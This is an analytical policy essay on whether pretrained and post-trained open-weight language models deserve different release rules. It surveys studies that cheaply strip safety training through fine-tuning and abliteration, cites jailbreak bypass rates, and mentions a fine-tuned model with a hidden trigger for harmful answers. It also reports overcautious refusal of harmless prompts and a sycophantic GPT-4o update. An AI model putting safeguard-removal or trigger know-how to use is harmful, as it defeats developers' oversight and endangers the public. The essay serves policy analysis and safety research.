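# Should release rules treat pretrained and post-trained AI checkpoints differently?

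## Pretrained and post-trained checkpoints, and the case for one rule

A large language model is software that produces text, and nearly everything it can do depends on a long list of numbers called its weights. Developers set these weights through successive rounds of training and can save a copy at any point. Each saved copy is a checkpoint, and release rules mostly concern two of them. The pretrained checkpoint, or base model, is saved after large-scale training to predict text. The post-trained checkpoint is saved after further training has turned the base model into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses some requests. Developers usually publish it as the "instruct" or "chat" version. They can post either checkpoint online for anyone to download, and lawmakers have to decide whether both should carry the same duties.

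Unlike a pretrained checkpoint, a post-trained one has been trained to refuse requests for help with a weapon. This difference seems at first to justify separate release rules. The case for a single rule rests on the claim that the difference matters little once the weights are public. Judging that claim requires some knowledge of what each stage of training puts into the weights.

### What training puts into the weights

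In its 2024 report on open models, the NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency, defined weights as the numerical values a model learns during training. These values determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights, enough computing hardware and widely available software can run the model.

Most of a model's training happens during pretraining. The developer feeds in text from across the internet, has the model predict the next fragment, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error, over trillions of fragments. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes runs that last weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The resulting base model is very good at continuing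 text. Given a question, it may answer it, or it may add more questions, because on many web pages a question is followed by others.

Post-training is all the training after pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on examples of the behaviour it wants. In reinforcement learning, the developer rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. People grade the outputs, or an automatic check does so for mathematics and code.

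Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) gave an early demonstration of how much post-training changes a model in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired 40 contractors and fine-tuned OpenAI's base model, GPT-3, on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. The contractors also ranked competing outputs, and the researchers used these rankings to train a second model to predict which output a person would prefer. They then used its predictions as the reward in a final round of reinforcement learning. The contractors preferred the resulting model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They also preferred a tuned model with 1.3 billion weights to the base model with 175 billion.

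In the same experiment, when the researchers put a few worked examples into the base model's prompt, the preference for the tuned version fell from 85% to 71%. Ouyang and colleagues observed that GPT-3 could already do many of the tasks, but only with more careful prompting. So part of what post-training adds is easier access to abilities already in the pretrained weights. It is harder to say how large that part is for newer models, since Bengio and colleagues report that gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use.

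### Ability and restraint

Post-training has two opposing effects on the risk of misuse. It adds usable ability by teaching the model to follow instructions, keep to the task, write working code and operate tools. It also adds restraint through safety training, which teaches the model to refuse or avoid harmful requests. Ouyang and colleagues already listed "helpful" and "harmless" as separate aims.

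A developer who pursues only the first aim gets a "helpful-only" version, an assistant with the added ability and little or none of the restraint. Developers make such versions mainly for testing, because refusals can lower a model's scores. In its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says refusals lowered scores on several of its biological and chemical tests, so it took those scores from an earlier helpful-only snapshot. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss scored zero on one set of written biology questions because it declined to answer them.

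The separation is imperfect. Developers often train for usefulness and refusal together, in which case a helpful-only checkpoint exists only if they build one deliberately. Anthropic also found that its helpful-only model still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of sensitive biology tasks.

Still, the distinction clears up a common confusion. A pretrained checkpoint lacks both the restraint and the added ability of a post-trained one, so comparing them changes two things at once. Stripping the safety training out of a published assistant produces something close to the helpful-only version rather than the base model.

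### Open weights and hosted access

Most people use language models through an app or a programming interface, while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Bengio and colleagues describe a scale that runs from models nobody outside the developer can use, through hosted access and hosted fine-tuning, to weights that anyone can download, with or without the training code and data. A release is open-weight if anyone can download the weights.

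A company that hosts a model can monitor requests, limit their rate, block accounts and shut down misuse (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025, *Beyond Release*). It can also offer one model on different terms to different people. Anthropic, for example, describes Fable 5.1 as the general-access configuration with safeguards and Mythos 5.1 as the configuration without them. A host can also withdraw an update. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, learned from outside testers that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm, and went back to the old one (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*). OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights people were downloading more than three million times a month.

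Casper and colleagues note that once a model's weights are released, filters outside the model are trivial to switch off. The only protections that remain in an open release are therefore those in the weights, which come from safety training and from what the developer kept out of the pretraining data. The choice of checkpoint looks especially important for open releases because a hosted model has other layers of protection besides safety training.

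Hosting a model doesn't guarantee that its safety training stays intact either. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) stresses that researchers have also undone safety training through a commercial fine-tuning service, without holding the weights. And publishing a model's weights doesn't mean everyone can run it. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Instruct on one's own machines took at least eight high-end processors, worth about $200,000, though renting is often easier. This hurdle applies to both checkpoints, since a base model and the assistant built from it normally have the same number of weights and cost the same to run.

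### What a release rule can require

A proposal to treat two checkpoints alike is vague unless it specifies in what respects. Bengio and colleagues describe a dispute over whether open-weight models should face special requirements, such as more rigorous testing, or receive special exemptions, such as from reporting. The duties under discussion fall into six groups.

- Testing before release, by the developer or by outsiders. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, grade outside access from plain querying up to full access with the ability to fine-tune, and note that querying a helpful-only version gives evaluators a better idea of the upper limit of what a model can do.
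- Documentation of how the developer built and evaluated the model. Reports of incidents after release belong here as well.
- Safeguards in the model itself, through filtering of the training data or through safety training.
- Security against theft. For published weights this duty has lost its object, but it still matters for versions the developer holds back, a helpful-only one for instance.
- Prior approval, meaning conditions that a developer must meet before it may publish. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* proposes stricter conditions for more advanced systems, with some weights perhaps going only to verified users.
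- Liability for harm afterwards. It may fall on the original developer or on a downstream modifier, someone else who changes a released model. Bengio and colleagues call it unclear who should answer for a modified model.

### The argument for one rule

The argument has three premises.

1. Anyone who holds released weights can remove the safety training from them cheaply.
2. Anyone who holds a pretrained checkpoint can put it to harmful use with little extra work.
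3. The duties on a release should follow what people can reach with the weights, not how the model behaves by default.

Therefore a pretrained checkpoint and the post-trained checkpoint made from it should carry the same duties.

Applying one rule to both checkpoints of a model does not imply that all open models should be treated the same. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) objects to judging very different models under a single "open-weight" label. Release rules could address that objection by sorting models into tiers by capability, while still putting both checkpoints of each model in the same tier.

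The first two premises support different halves of the conclusion, but they are easy to confuse because in both, a small amount of work changes what a model will do. Let R(c, b) be the reachable capability of checkpoint c, meaning the most that a given actor could get out of it with a budget b of further work. Under premise 3, one rule for both checkpoints makes sense if R(post-trained, b) and R(pretrained, b) are about equal for the budgets that matter.

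Premise 1 delivers one side of that equation. If a modest budget pays for removing the restraint, the holder of the assistant ends up with roughly a helpful-only model, which should be at least as useful as the base. So R(post-trained, b) is at least R(pretrained, b), and the tuned version is no safer than the base. (A small assumption hides here, that post-training has not damaged the abilities in question. Ouyang and colleagues did see their tuned models lose ground on a few standard language tests, though a change to the training recovered most of it.)

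Premise 1 alone does not show that the base model is as dangerous as the tuned one. Suppose that removing an assistant's safety training takes an afternoon, while turning a base model into a competent assistant takes a skilled team several months. Premise 1 is then true, but the base model is still safer to publish, because whoever downloads it has to supply the missing ability. Only premise 2 rules this out, by holding that R(pretrained, b) is about as high as R(post-trained, b) at the same modest budget. In principle, the base model could equally be the more dangerous release, if safety training were hard to remove and base models were easy to misuse.

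The two premises are not equally well supported. On the first, *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarizes a growing literature as finding that safety training is shallow and cheap to reverse when the weights are available. There are good general reasons to accept the second. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, and Chan, Bucknall and colleagues (2023), in *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models*, argue that public weights spare others the prohibitive expense of pretraining. But knowledge in the weights still has to be turned into usable help, and the more capability developers add in post-training, the more the holder of a base model has to add themselves.

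What counts as "little extra work" also depends on who does it. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could do substantial further post-training but couldn't build such a model from scratch. Premise 2 may well hold for that attacker but may fail for a novice with a laptop, even with the same checkpoint. Premise 1 still holds for the novice, because other people have already posted versions of many open models with the refusals removed.

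Premise 3 is a different kind of claim, about what law ought to track. It has wide support on the technical side. Wallace and colleagues see "one key flaw" in the usual practice of reporting how often an open model refuses unsafe prompts: it measures the released version, which a determined attacker will modify. They therefore fine-tuned gpt-oss themselves, first to stop it refusing and then to make it as capable as they could in biology and in hacking. They started from a nearly finished post-trained checkpoint, so the experiment bears on premises 1 and 3 but not premise 2. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adopts the same standard for open releases in general, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that worst-case assessment of open-weight models requires analysing them after malicious fine-tuning.

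One can accept all of this and still reject the premise as a guide to law. In *Politicians can’t change math*, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard (2024) insists that people can change a released model, and concludes that no developer can guarantee its model will never cause harm. In *What policy makers need to know about AI*, he recommends that legislators regulate systems rather than models. A system here is the finished product built around a model, such as ChatGPT. On that view, the law would attach no duties to either checkpoint merely as a set of weights.

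Reachable capability also differs from added danger. The NTIA recommends looking at marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what people could already do with existing models and other technologies. Wallace and colleagues also made that comparison, and judged that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open models already available. Bengio and colleagues warn that such small additions can add up over successive releases. By this measure, once a developer has published one of a pair of checkpoints, the other adds only what people could not already get from the first.

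### The rival positions

There are three alternatives to a single rule. One is to set stricter duties for base models, because they have had no safety training. Another is to set lighter duties for them, because they lack the ability that post-training adds and are harder to use. The third is to decide separately for each kind of duty, so a developer might have to run the same tests on both checkpoints but provide different safeguards or documentation for each.

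## Which checkpoints developers publish

A separate rule for pretrained checkpoints would affect only developers who publish them. Every release in the table below includes the post-trained checkpoint, but only some also include the pretrained one.

| Release | Date | Pretrained checkpoint | Post-trained checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3.2 1B | September 2024 | Published | Published |
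| Google, Gemma 3 12B | March 2025 | Published | Published |
| Alibaba, Qwen3 8B | April 2025 | Published | Published |
| OpenAI, gpt-oss (20b and 120b) | August 2025 | Not published | Published |
| Swiss AI Initiative, Apertus 1.5 (8B and 70B) | July 2026 | Published | Published |
| Meta, Muse Spark Open | October 2026 | Unconfirmed | Published |
| Mistral, Large 4 | October 2026 | Unconfirmed | Published |
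| Moonshot, Kimi K3.1 Pro | By December 2026 | Unconfirmed | Published |
| Amazon, Ergo | December 2026 | Unconfirmed | Published |

The evidence for Llama, Gemma and Qwen comes from researchers who ran the models. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) tests Llama 3.2 1B and its Instruct version as two separate public checkpoints. *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) compares the Apertus base models with the pretrained versions of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 8B. OpenAI released gpt-oss as two reasoning models, post-trained to work through a problem in writing before answering.

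Catalogues can mislead readers about which developers publish base models. The European Open Source AI Index scores base weights and end-user weights separately, and its entry for Apertus 1.0 links to different files for each. Its GPT OSS entry also lists base weights as available, but the link leads to the same post-trained files as the end-user entry. Under the index's rules, the base entry copies the end-user one wherever the distinction doesn't apply. A regulator who relied on the base-weights column would wrongly count OpenAI as a publisher of base models.

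The newest releases are harder to classify because it is unclear whether any of the four discussed here included a pretrained checkpoint. Amazon (2026) presents Ergo as an "agentic reasoning model", and Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model built for coding and agentic work, so both companies have clearly published post-trained weights. TrustList's *Ergo* lists three downloads for Amazon's model, but they contain the same checkpoint at three levels of numerical precision. Amazon also counts Mistral Large 4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro as open-weight models and ran both on its coding tests.

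A checkpoint missing from a launch announcement may still be published later, so its absence doesn't establish a policy. Companies write these announcements for customers, who mostly want the assistant. Swiss AI promised the intermediate checkpoints "in the coming weeks" in the model card for *Apertus v1.5 8B*, the smaller Apertus 1.5 model. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Mistral have all published base models before, including DeepSeek-V3-Base (December 2024), Kimi-K2-Base (July 2025) and Mistral 7B (September 2023), but a company can choose differently for each release, so past releases don't establish a policy either.

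### The reasons developers give

The reasons developers give for opening a model's weights rarely explain their choice of checkpoint. For example, Amazon reports that customers wanted to run a model on their own hardware or customise it with their own data, and a post-trained checkpoint is enough for both.

OpenAI published its tuned models after worst-case tests. Its warnings about malicious fine-tuning apply as much to those models as to the base model, so they don't justify holding back only the base model. According to Transformer, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar capability within weeks and presented no comparable evaluations, so outsiders cannot tell how either company weighed the risk.

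Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reports that Meta is keeping its more advanced Muse Wonder proprietary for reasons of security and performance. Meta was choosing between a stronger and a weaker model, rather than between the base and post-trained checkpoints of the same model.

The Apertus team gives the clearest reasons for publishing a base model. Xu and colleagues want outsiders to be able to trace every claim about the model to something they can download. They also want to let institutions that cannot afford to train a model from scratch continue training this one. EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* announcement adds that full openness helps organisations with governance and compliance.

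Developers have given reasons for publishing the base model but, at least for gpt-oss and Ergo, no clear reason for leaving it out. Possible motives include safety, lack of demand, the cost of supporting a second product, and a wish to keep competitors from building on the base model.

### Apertus 1.5 in detail

Apertus is a good test case because its developers published nearly everything. ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre lead the project, and AIAL's *Apertus v1.5* (2026) dates the release to 14 July 2026. The model comes in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. For the smaller one, the team set up five repositories (download pages) on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing model weights. One holds the pretrained checkpoint, and the other four hold the model after each later stage of training: supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, training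 on preferred answers, and alignment with a published charter of principles. The larger model did not go through the last stage and has four repositories.

The licence is Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the weights, including commercially. To download them, a user has to log in, accept the licence and an acceptable-use policy, and share an email address and username with the developers. Xu and colleagues say this records the user's agreement to the policy and lets the team contact people who deploy the model about updates.

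The gate does little to restrict access. A third party who posted a converted copy, *Apertus 1.5 8B*, reproduced the gate but approves every request automatically. A copy of the previous version's base model with the gate removed, *Apertus 8B 2509 ungated*, was online by 8 September 2025, a week after the date on the Apertus 1.0 policy. Its uploader called the original gate "privacy-violating". In a thread titled *Apertus* on the Open Source Initiative's forum, a contributor pointed out that the policy adds obligations missing from the Apache licence, and asked what happens to them when someone who accepted the policy passes the model on.

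Under the "acceptable use" terms shown at the Apertus 1.0 gate, the user agrees to indemnify ETH Zurich and EPFL against third-party claims and takes responsibility for any personal data the model produces. The terms do not list forbidden purposes. The developers also strongly advise users to download a filter every six months that removes personal data from the output. Version 1.5 does not have such a filter yet. Swiss AI instead advises people to download new weights every six months, because it handles deletion requests by changing its training data and releasing updated models. The old weights still work for anyone who does not update.

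Before the release, Xu and colleagues made "abliterated" versions of each candidate for safety testing, with the ability to refuse edited out of the weights, and gave outside evaluators access to them. Reviewers checked by hand how useful the models were for weapons, dual-use work and child sexual abuse, and a single likely and serious risk could have stopped the release. The team keeps the test criteria private because publishing them could help a malicious reader. An abliterated final model is close to a helpful-only version, so this testing probably covers much of the risk from the base model too.

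The published 8B model complied with 1.3% of plainly worded harmful requests on one standard test, but with 31.5% of those that people had disguised to get past its refusals. Xu and colleagues conclude that the models' limited capability is the main protection against malicious use, and alignment is secondary. That reasoning would not apply to a much more capable model.

The team is equally open about ordinary failures. On short factual questions, the 8B model made something up 71.5% of the time and the 70B model 59.6%. Both refuse too many harmless requests and sometimes claim that another company built them. The team did not design the post-training for agentic use, and neither model can combine tool use with its thinking mode.

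### Terms and cards within one family

The base and instruct models of Apertus 1.0 had the same licence, gate and policy text. For version 1.5, Xu and colleagues put the checkpoints from each stage of post-training under the same licence and gating as the final models.

Identical terms make sense here because the policy deals with personal data and legal claims, and the two checkpoints learned from the same pretraining data. If a model can reproduce someone's address from a web page in that data, that is as much a problem in the base version as in the assistant.

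Using the same description for pretrained and post-trained checkpoints is harder to defend. The model card for the base version of the Swiss National AI Institute's *Apertus* 1.0 lists post-training methods, advertises tool use and shows users how to prompt the model in chat format. Most of this describes the instruct version, so the card would mislead someone who relied on it to find out what they had downloaded. The card also has a table comparing Apertus with "other pretrained models", including gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI published only after post-training.

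The developers did better with a later, smaller model, Swiss AI's *Apertus v1.1 4B*. In the base version's card, they explain that it is meant for completing text and does not support chat templates, the fixed formats that mark who is speaking in a conversation. The base models in that family come only at full precision, while the instruct versions also come in compressed forms that need less memory. Anyone with some skill can compress a base model themselves, but the instruct version is easier for a beginner to run.

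Gates and policies can also differ between developers for reasons unrelated to the checkpoint. OpenAI combined Apache 2.0 with its own usage policy, while Amazon wrote its own licence for Ergo. The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) explains that users may modify, fine-tune and redistribute the model under an acceptable-use policy, but that a company with more than $20 million in annual revenue needs a separate agreement to offer Ergo as a hosted service. That condition protects Amazon's cloud business and has little to do with how dangerous the weights are.

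### What people do with base models

Researchers use base models to find out where a behaviour comes from. If an assistant is biased or recites a copyrighted book, the cause may lie in pretraining or in what the developer did afterwards, and researchers can tell most directly by testing the model at both points. VentureBeat's *This researcher turned OpenAI’s open weights model gpt-oss-20b into a non-reasoning base* (2025) reports that some researchers also like base models because their output is more varied and can reveal how a model stores its training data.

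Apertus provides two examples of what such comparisons can uncover, the first involving long documents. On a test of finding information in inputs of about 128,000 tokens (the fragments of text a model reads), the 8B base model scored 61.5%. After supervised fine-tuning on shorter texts, it scored 18.9%, and the team needed an extra round of training on long texts to bring it back to 59.5%. Nobody outside the team could have seen this drop and recovery during post-training from the final model alone.

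Xu and colleagues tested model checkpoints on prompts that resemble harmful requests but are mostly harmless. An 8B model refused 3.6% of them after supervised fine-tuning and 81.5% after the alignment stages. Most of the increase came from training on preferred answers. Some of the prompts deserve a refusal, so the increase is more informative than either rate alone. A builder who finds the final model too cautious can go back to an earlier checkpoint and align it differently.

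Developers also use pretrained checkpoints to save money. The Apertus team made version 1.5 by pretraining version 1.0 further, on another 4 trillion tokens for the small model and 2 trillion for the large one. They estimate that the logged training runs for version 1.5 used about 1.1 gigawatt-hours of electricity, compared with about 5 for pretraining version 1.0. An outside institution could also continue the pretraining to add a new language or specialist field, since it has the same weights and the recipe.

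Businesses also want early checkpoints. Amazon's Nova Forge service sells customers access to checkpoints of its Nova models so that they can mix in their own data at various stages of training. eCommerceNews names Booking.com, Reddit and Sony among the users. Customers deploy the resulting models on Amazon's cloud, so a developer can meet some of this demand without publishing any weights. This arrangement suits academic researchers less well, because they need to inspect the weights and let others repeat their work.

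Much ordinary customisation doesn't need a base model. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) describes Meta's release of Muse Spark Open with software support for further fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company that wants an assistant for its own documents will usually do better to start from a working assistant. Without the base model, users mainly lose the ability to compare the model before and after post-training, and a starting point free of the developer's choices about style, caution and values.

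Outsiders have approximated a withheld base model by working backwards from the tuned release, as VentureBeat reported of gpt-oss within two weeks of its launch. An approximation may be good enough for someone who only wants text without refusals, but it is of limited use to a scientist who wants to know exactly how pretraining shaped the weights. So once the tuned version is public, withholding the base model probably hinders researchers more than it hinders people with bad intentions.

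### Derivatives, and versions without safeguards

Other people soon publish variations on whatever the developer publishes. In a November 2026 study, Han and Takahashi searched Hugging Face for small text models of 1 to 2 billion weights and picked four popular ones from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek families. Together, the four had about 2,700 derivatives, not counting any whose uploaders hadn't tagged the model they started from. DeepSeek's model was itself a derivative of Alibaba's Qwen.

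Some derivatives, known as abliterated models, are made only to remove the safeguards. Transformer reports that hundreds of abliterated versions of gpt-oss appeared after its release in August 2025. Puresource News cites a count by NCITE, a US research centre on terrorism, that found more than 6,000 abliterated models on Hugging Face by the middle of 2026. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) explains part of the growth: abliteration used to take time and deep expertise but had recently become much easier.

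These upload counts are weak evidence of use, because Hugging Face can hold the same abliterated model in several sizes and formats, and many uploads may have hardly any users. But abliteration only makes sense for a model that refuses, so almost all of these thousands of models began as post-trained checkpoints. People who wanted a Llama, Gemma or Qwen model without refusals could have downloaded a base version. That so many instead removed refusals from a post-trained model suggests that they wanted the ability that post-training adds, and that a base model was a poor substitute.

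## How durable safety training is once weights are released

Premise 1 is that anyone with released weights can remove their safety training with little effort. The thousands of abliterated models on Hugging Face show that people do remove it, but not how much effort this takes, how well the resulting models work or how dangerous they are. Since 2023, researchers have measured the effort well but the danger less well.

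### The first removal experiments

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on small sets of harmful examples, the smallest containing ten. They then tested each model on 330 requests that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit, had GPT-4 grade the answers, and counted the share with the worst grade. The paper's headline price of under $0.20 is what OpenAI charged to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was a hosted model. The Llama result is the relevant one for released weights.

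In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) fine-tuned the largest Llama 2-Chat model to undo its safety training. It had been the most capable open-weight model when Meta released it. They spent less than $200, including rent for a single GPU, a chip used to train and run AI models. The original model refused 744 of 783 harmful questions, and the altered one refused 5. They got similar results with two smaller Llama 2-Chat models and with Mistral's Mixtral.

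*Badllama 3* (Volkov, 2024) removed safety training from Meta's next generation of models in minutes. Volkov reports that removal took hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022 and tens in 2023. Much of the reduction came from general progress in fine-tuning, which companies pursue for commercial reasons, so removal takes less compute over time even if nobody works on it directly.

| Study | Model | Cost and time | Result |
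|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo (hosted) | Under $0.20 | Harmful answers rose from 1.8% to 88.8% |
| Qi and colleagues | Llama-2-7b-Chat | Ten examples | Harmful answers rose from 0.3% to 50% (80% with fifty examples) |
| Lermen and colleagues | Llama 2-Chat 70B | Under $200, one GPU | Refusals fell from 95% to 0.6% |
| Volkov | Llama 3 8B | Under $0.50 in 5 minutes; 1 minute with newer methods | Complied about as often as under the best known jailbreaks |
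| Volkov | Llama 3 70B | Under $2.50 in 45 minutes; 30 minutes with newer methods | As for the 8B model |

The percentages come from different tests, so they show the direction of change more reliably than differences between models. The "before" figures also make the original models look slightly safer than they were, because some of their refusals could be bypassed without changing the weights. Lermen and colleagues found that a simple jailbreak, a prompt written to get round refusals, cut the refusal rate of the unmodified Llama 2-Chat models to between 35% and 55%.

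### Larger and newer models

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) later extended these results to much bigger models in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*. They stripped the safety training from ten open models in two families, Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, ranging from half a billion to 405 billion weights. The Llama models typically complied with fewer than 5% of requests about biological weapons as released, and with up to 95% after the safety training was removed.

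Dombrowski and colleagues say that removing safety training takes fairly little computation at every model size. Their software can do it on one machine with eight high-end chips for models with up to about 300 billion weights, and they handled the 405-billion model separately. Running a model that large takes a similar machine anyway, so anyone with the hardware to use it can probably remove its safety training too.

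Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that these models had rather basic safety training. OpenAI's gpt-oss is a harder test because OpenAI post-trained it with its latest safety methods. Wallace and colleagues still reduced its refusals of unsafe prompts to nearly 0% while keeping its scores on a difficult science exam. They had OpenAI's own training software, which an outsider would lack, but outsiders posted hundreds of abliterated versions of gpt-oss without it. The seven-figure budget in Wallace and colleagues' study was the assumed ceiling for a whole attack, which included attempts to make the model more capable as well as removing its refusals.

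Developers cannot recall published weights, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out, so the safety training in a release has to withstand every removal method that people invent later. Developers have tried to build tamper-resistant models, but Dombrowski and colleagues cite follow-up work that found two such attempts fairly brittle.

### Why removal is cheap

Developers may use thousands or even millions of examples to teach a model to refuse, but ten to a hundred examples can undo most of that training. Two lines of research help explain this imbalance. One studies what safety training changes inside a model, and the other studies how a model's behaviour shifts when training continues.

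Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, compared models just before and just after safety training. A language model passes its input through many layers, each of which multiplies the incoming numbers by a table of weights. Let W be one such table before safety training and ΔW the change that safety training makes to it. For an input a, the layer then computes

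Wa + ΔWa.

They found that ΔW is small and selective. ΔWa is close to zero for a harmless request, so the layer does almost exactly what it did before. For a harmful request, ΔWa adds something that W alone could hardly have produced. This pushes harmful requests into a separate cluster inside the model, which the model learns to refuse. A successful jailbreak looks much like a harmless request at this layer, so ΔW barely acts on it.

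Safety training does not erase the original weights, W, which still contain what the model learned earlier. The researchers also varied the strength of the change that training makes, ΔW, by using W + αΔW in place of W + ΔW. As α rose from 0 to 1, the model separated harmful from harmless requests more sharply, while its behaviour on harmless ones stayed much the same. For the weakest of the training methods, raising α above 1 made the model more resistant to jailbreaks. Since a single multiplier can strengthen or weaken the model's restraint, that restraint is unlikely to be deeply integrated with its abilities.

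Most of this evidence comes from small models trained on an artificial language, which let the researchers control which combinations of task and object counted as unsafe. They saw similar patterns when they repeated parts of the analysis on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. But there they compared Meta's pretrained checkpoints with its chat versions, so the differences reflect all of post-training, including instruction tuning. The evidence that isolates the effects of safety training therefore comes mainly from the small models.

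Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, offer a reason why so few examples are enough. They treat a model as a compressor of its training data, since a model that predicts a text well can also store it in less space. Suppose a model has learned from a large pretraining dataset D₁ and a small alignment dataset D₂, and someone then trains it on a little extra data. Under their assumptions, the model's fit to each of the older datasets worsens in inverse proportion to the dataset's size:

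|D₁| × Δ₁ ≈ |D₂| × Δ₂,

where Δ is the loss of fit. If the pretraining dataset is 10,000 times larger, the extra training damages what the model learned in alignment about 10,000 times as much. They compare this to pulling on two springs joined end to end, where the weak spring does nearly all the stretching.

In their experiments, models tended to drift back. The researchers tested three Llama models of up to 13 billion weights, and returning a model to an earlier stage of fine-tuning was easier than moving it forward in all 27 comparisons, although a few of the differences were tiny. In a second experiment, models trained on more safe examples started out safer but also lost their safety faster when the researchers then trained them on a small number of unsafe ones. Safety initially dropped more steeply in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

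If that trend continues, the safety training of today's much larger models should be even more fragile. But the largest model in the size comparison had only 7 billion weights, so this is a long extrapolation. Ji and colleagues also say the theory's main weakness is its assumption about how the training data are distributed.

On their account, extra training pulls an assistant back towards its pretrained behaviour, so it should damage the assistant's helpfulness as well as its refusals. Yet the models stripped of their refusals in the removal studies still follow instructions, probably because the examples used to remove refusals also show a model following instructions, which reinforces that part of post-training. Abliteration avoids the problem because it involves no further training.

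Henderson, Qi and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* that the fine-tuning in the ten-example experiments exposed abilities that were already in the weights. The altered models complied with many kinds of harmful request that did not appear in the new training examples, and ten examples could hardly have taught them all those skills.

### Losing safeguards by accident

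People also weaken safety training without meaning to. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the same two assistants on popular datasets of ordinary instructions and answers. After training on one dataset, the share of harmful answers rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. After training on another, it rose from 0.6% to 12.1% for Llama and from 4.5% to 23.9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Safety declined more on requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning.

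Henderson and colleagues imagine a company that customises an assistant for a school app and never notices that its safeguards have weakened. Screening the company's training data would not help much, because filters look for toxic material and studies have found that as few as 100 non-toxic examples can severely damage safeguards (*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, 2026).

The researchers in those experiments did the fine-tuning themselves, whereas Han and Takahashi tested models that other people had published. They counted about 2,700 derivatives to find candidates, but their main safety comparison covers only 14 small models: the original Llama and Qwen assistants, eight Llama relatives and four Qwen relatives. On a 100-point safety scale, the Llama relatives scored an average of 4.9 points below the original, while the Qwen relatives scored slightly above theirs. Han and Takahashi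 conclude that the degradation is "not a uniform safety collapse".

Even the Llama figure probably overstates accidental loss. One of the eight relatives is Meta's pretrained checkpoint, which had no safety training to lose, and another was deliberately abliterated. Without the pretrained checkpoint, the average drop is 3.1 points, and the drop on a separate scale for assistance with cyberattacks shrinks from 4.8 points to 0.6.

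Individual derivatives also varied widely around the averages. One Llama derivative scored 6 points safer than the original and another 14 points less safe. The Qwen derivative with the biggest safety gain, 18 points, scored 30 points lower on accepting harmless requests, so it may simply have been refusing more requests of every kind. In both families, general knowledge and reasoning scores fell by more than 9 points on average, a larger drop than in safety.

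The pretrained Llama checkpoint scored 17.5 points below the assistant on safety, while the assistant's other seven relatives averaged 3.1 points below it. So in this panel, most of the restraint survived other people's modifications. The sample is very small, the models have only 1 to 2 billion weights, and the researchers favoured well-documented uploads, so careless modifications may do more damage. Still, premise 1 seems to describe what determined people can do much better than it describes what usually happens to a model after release.

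People who modify a model can repair some of the damage. When Qi and colleagues mixed examples of refusals into one of the ordinary datasets, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers fell from 31.8% to about 20%, still well above the original model's 5.5%. Han and Takahashi extract a patch once from the original assistant and add it to the assistant's derivatives. The patch raised average safety in the Llama group by 8.5 points, more than the group had lost, but for Qwen they report sharper trade-offs with general ability and refusals of harmless requests. *SafeTune* (2026), which describes a software library for auditing and repairing fine-tuned models, leaves open whether repairs survive repeated fine-tuning.

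Testing a model after fine-tuning should catch many accidental losses of safety training, but it is less reliable against someone who wants to deceive the tester. Qi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that gave answers with the highest harmfulness rating to 4.2% of plain test requests, but to 63.3% of requests that included a secret trigger.

### What a stripped model can do

Refusal tests measure whether a model tries to answer. Volkov warns that a model could score as fully compromised while producing gibberish. The figures in the table above, even if accurate, therefore don't establish that the models stripped of their safety training are dangerous.

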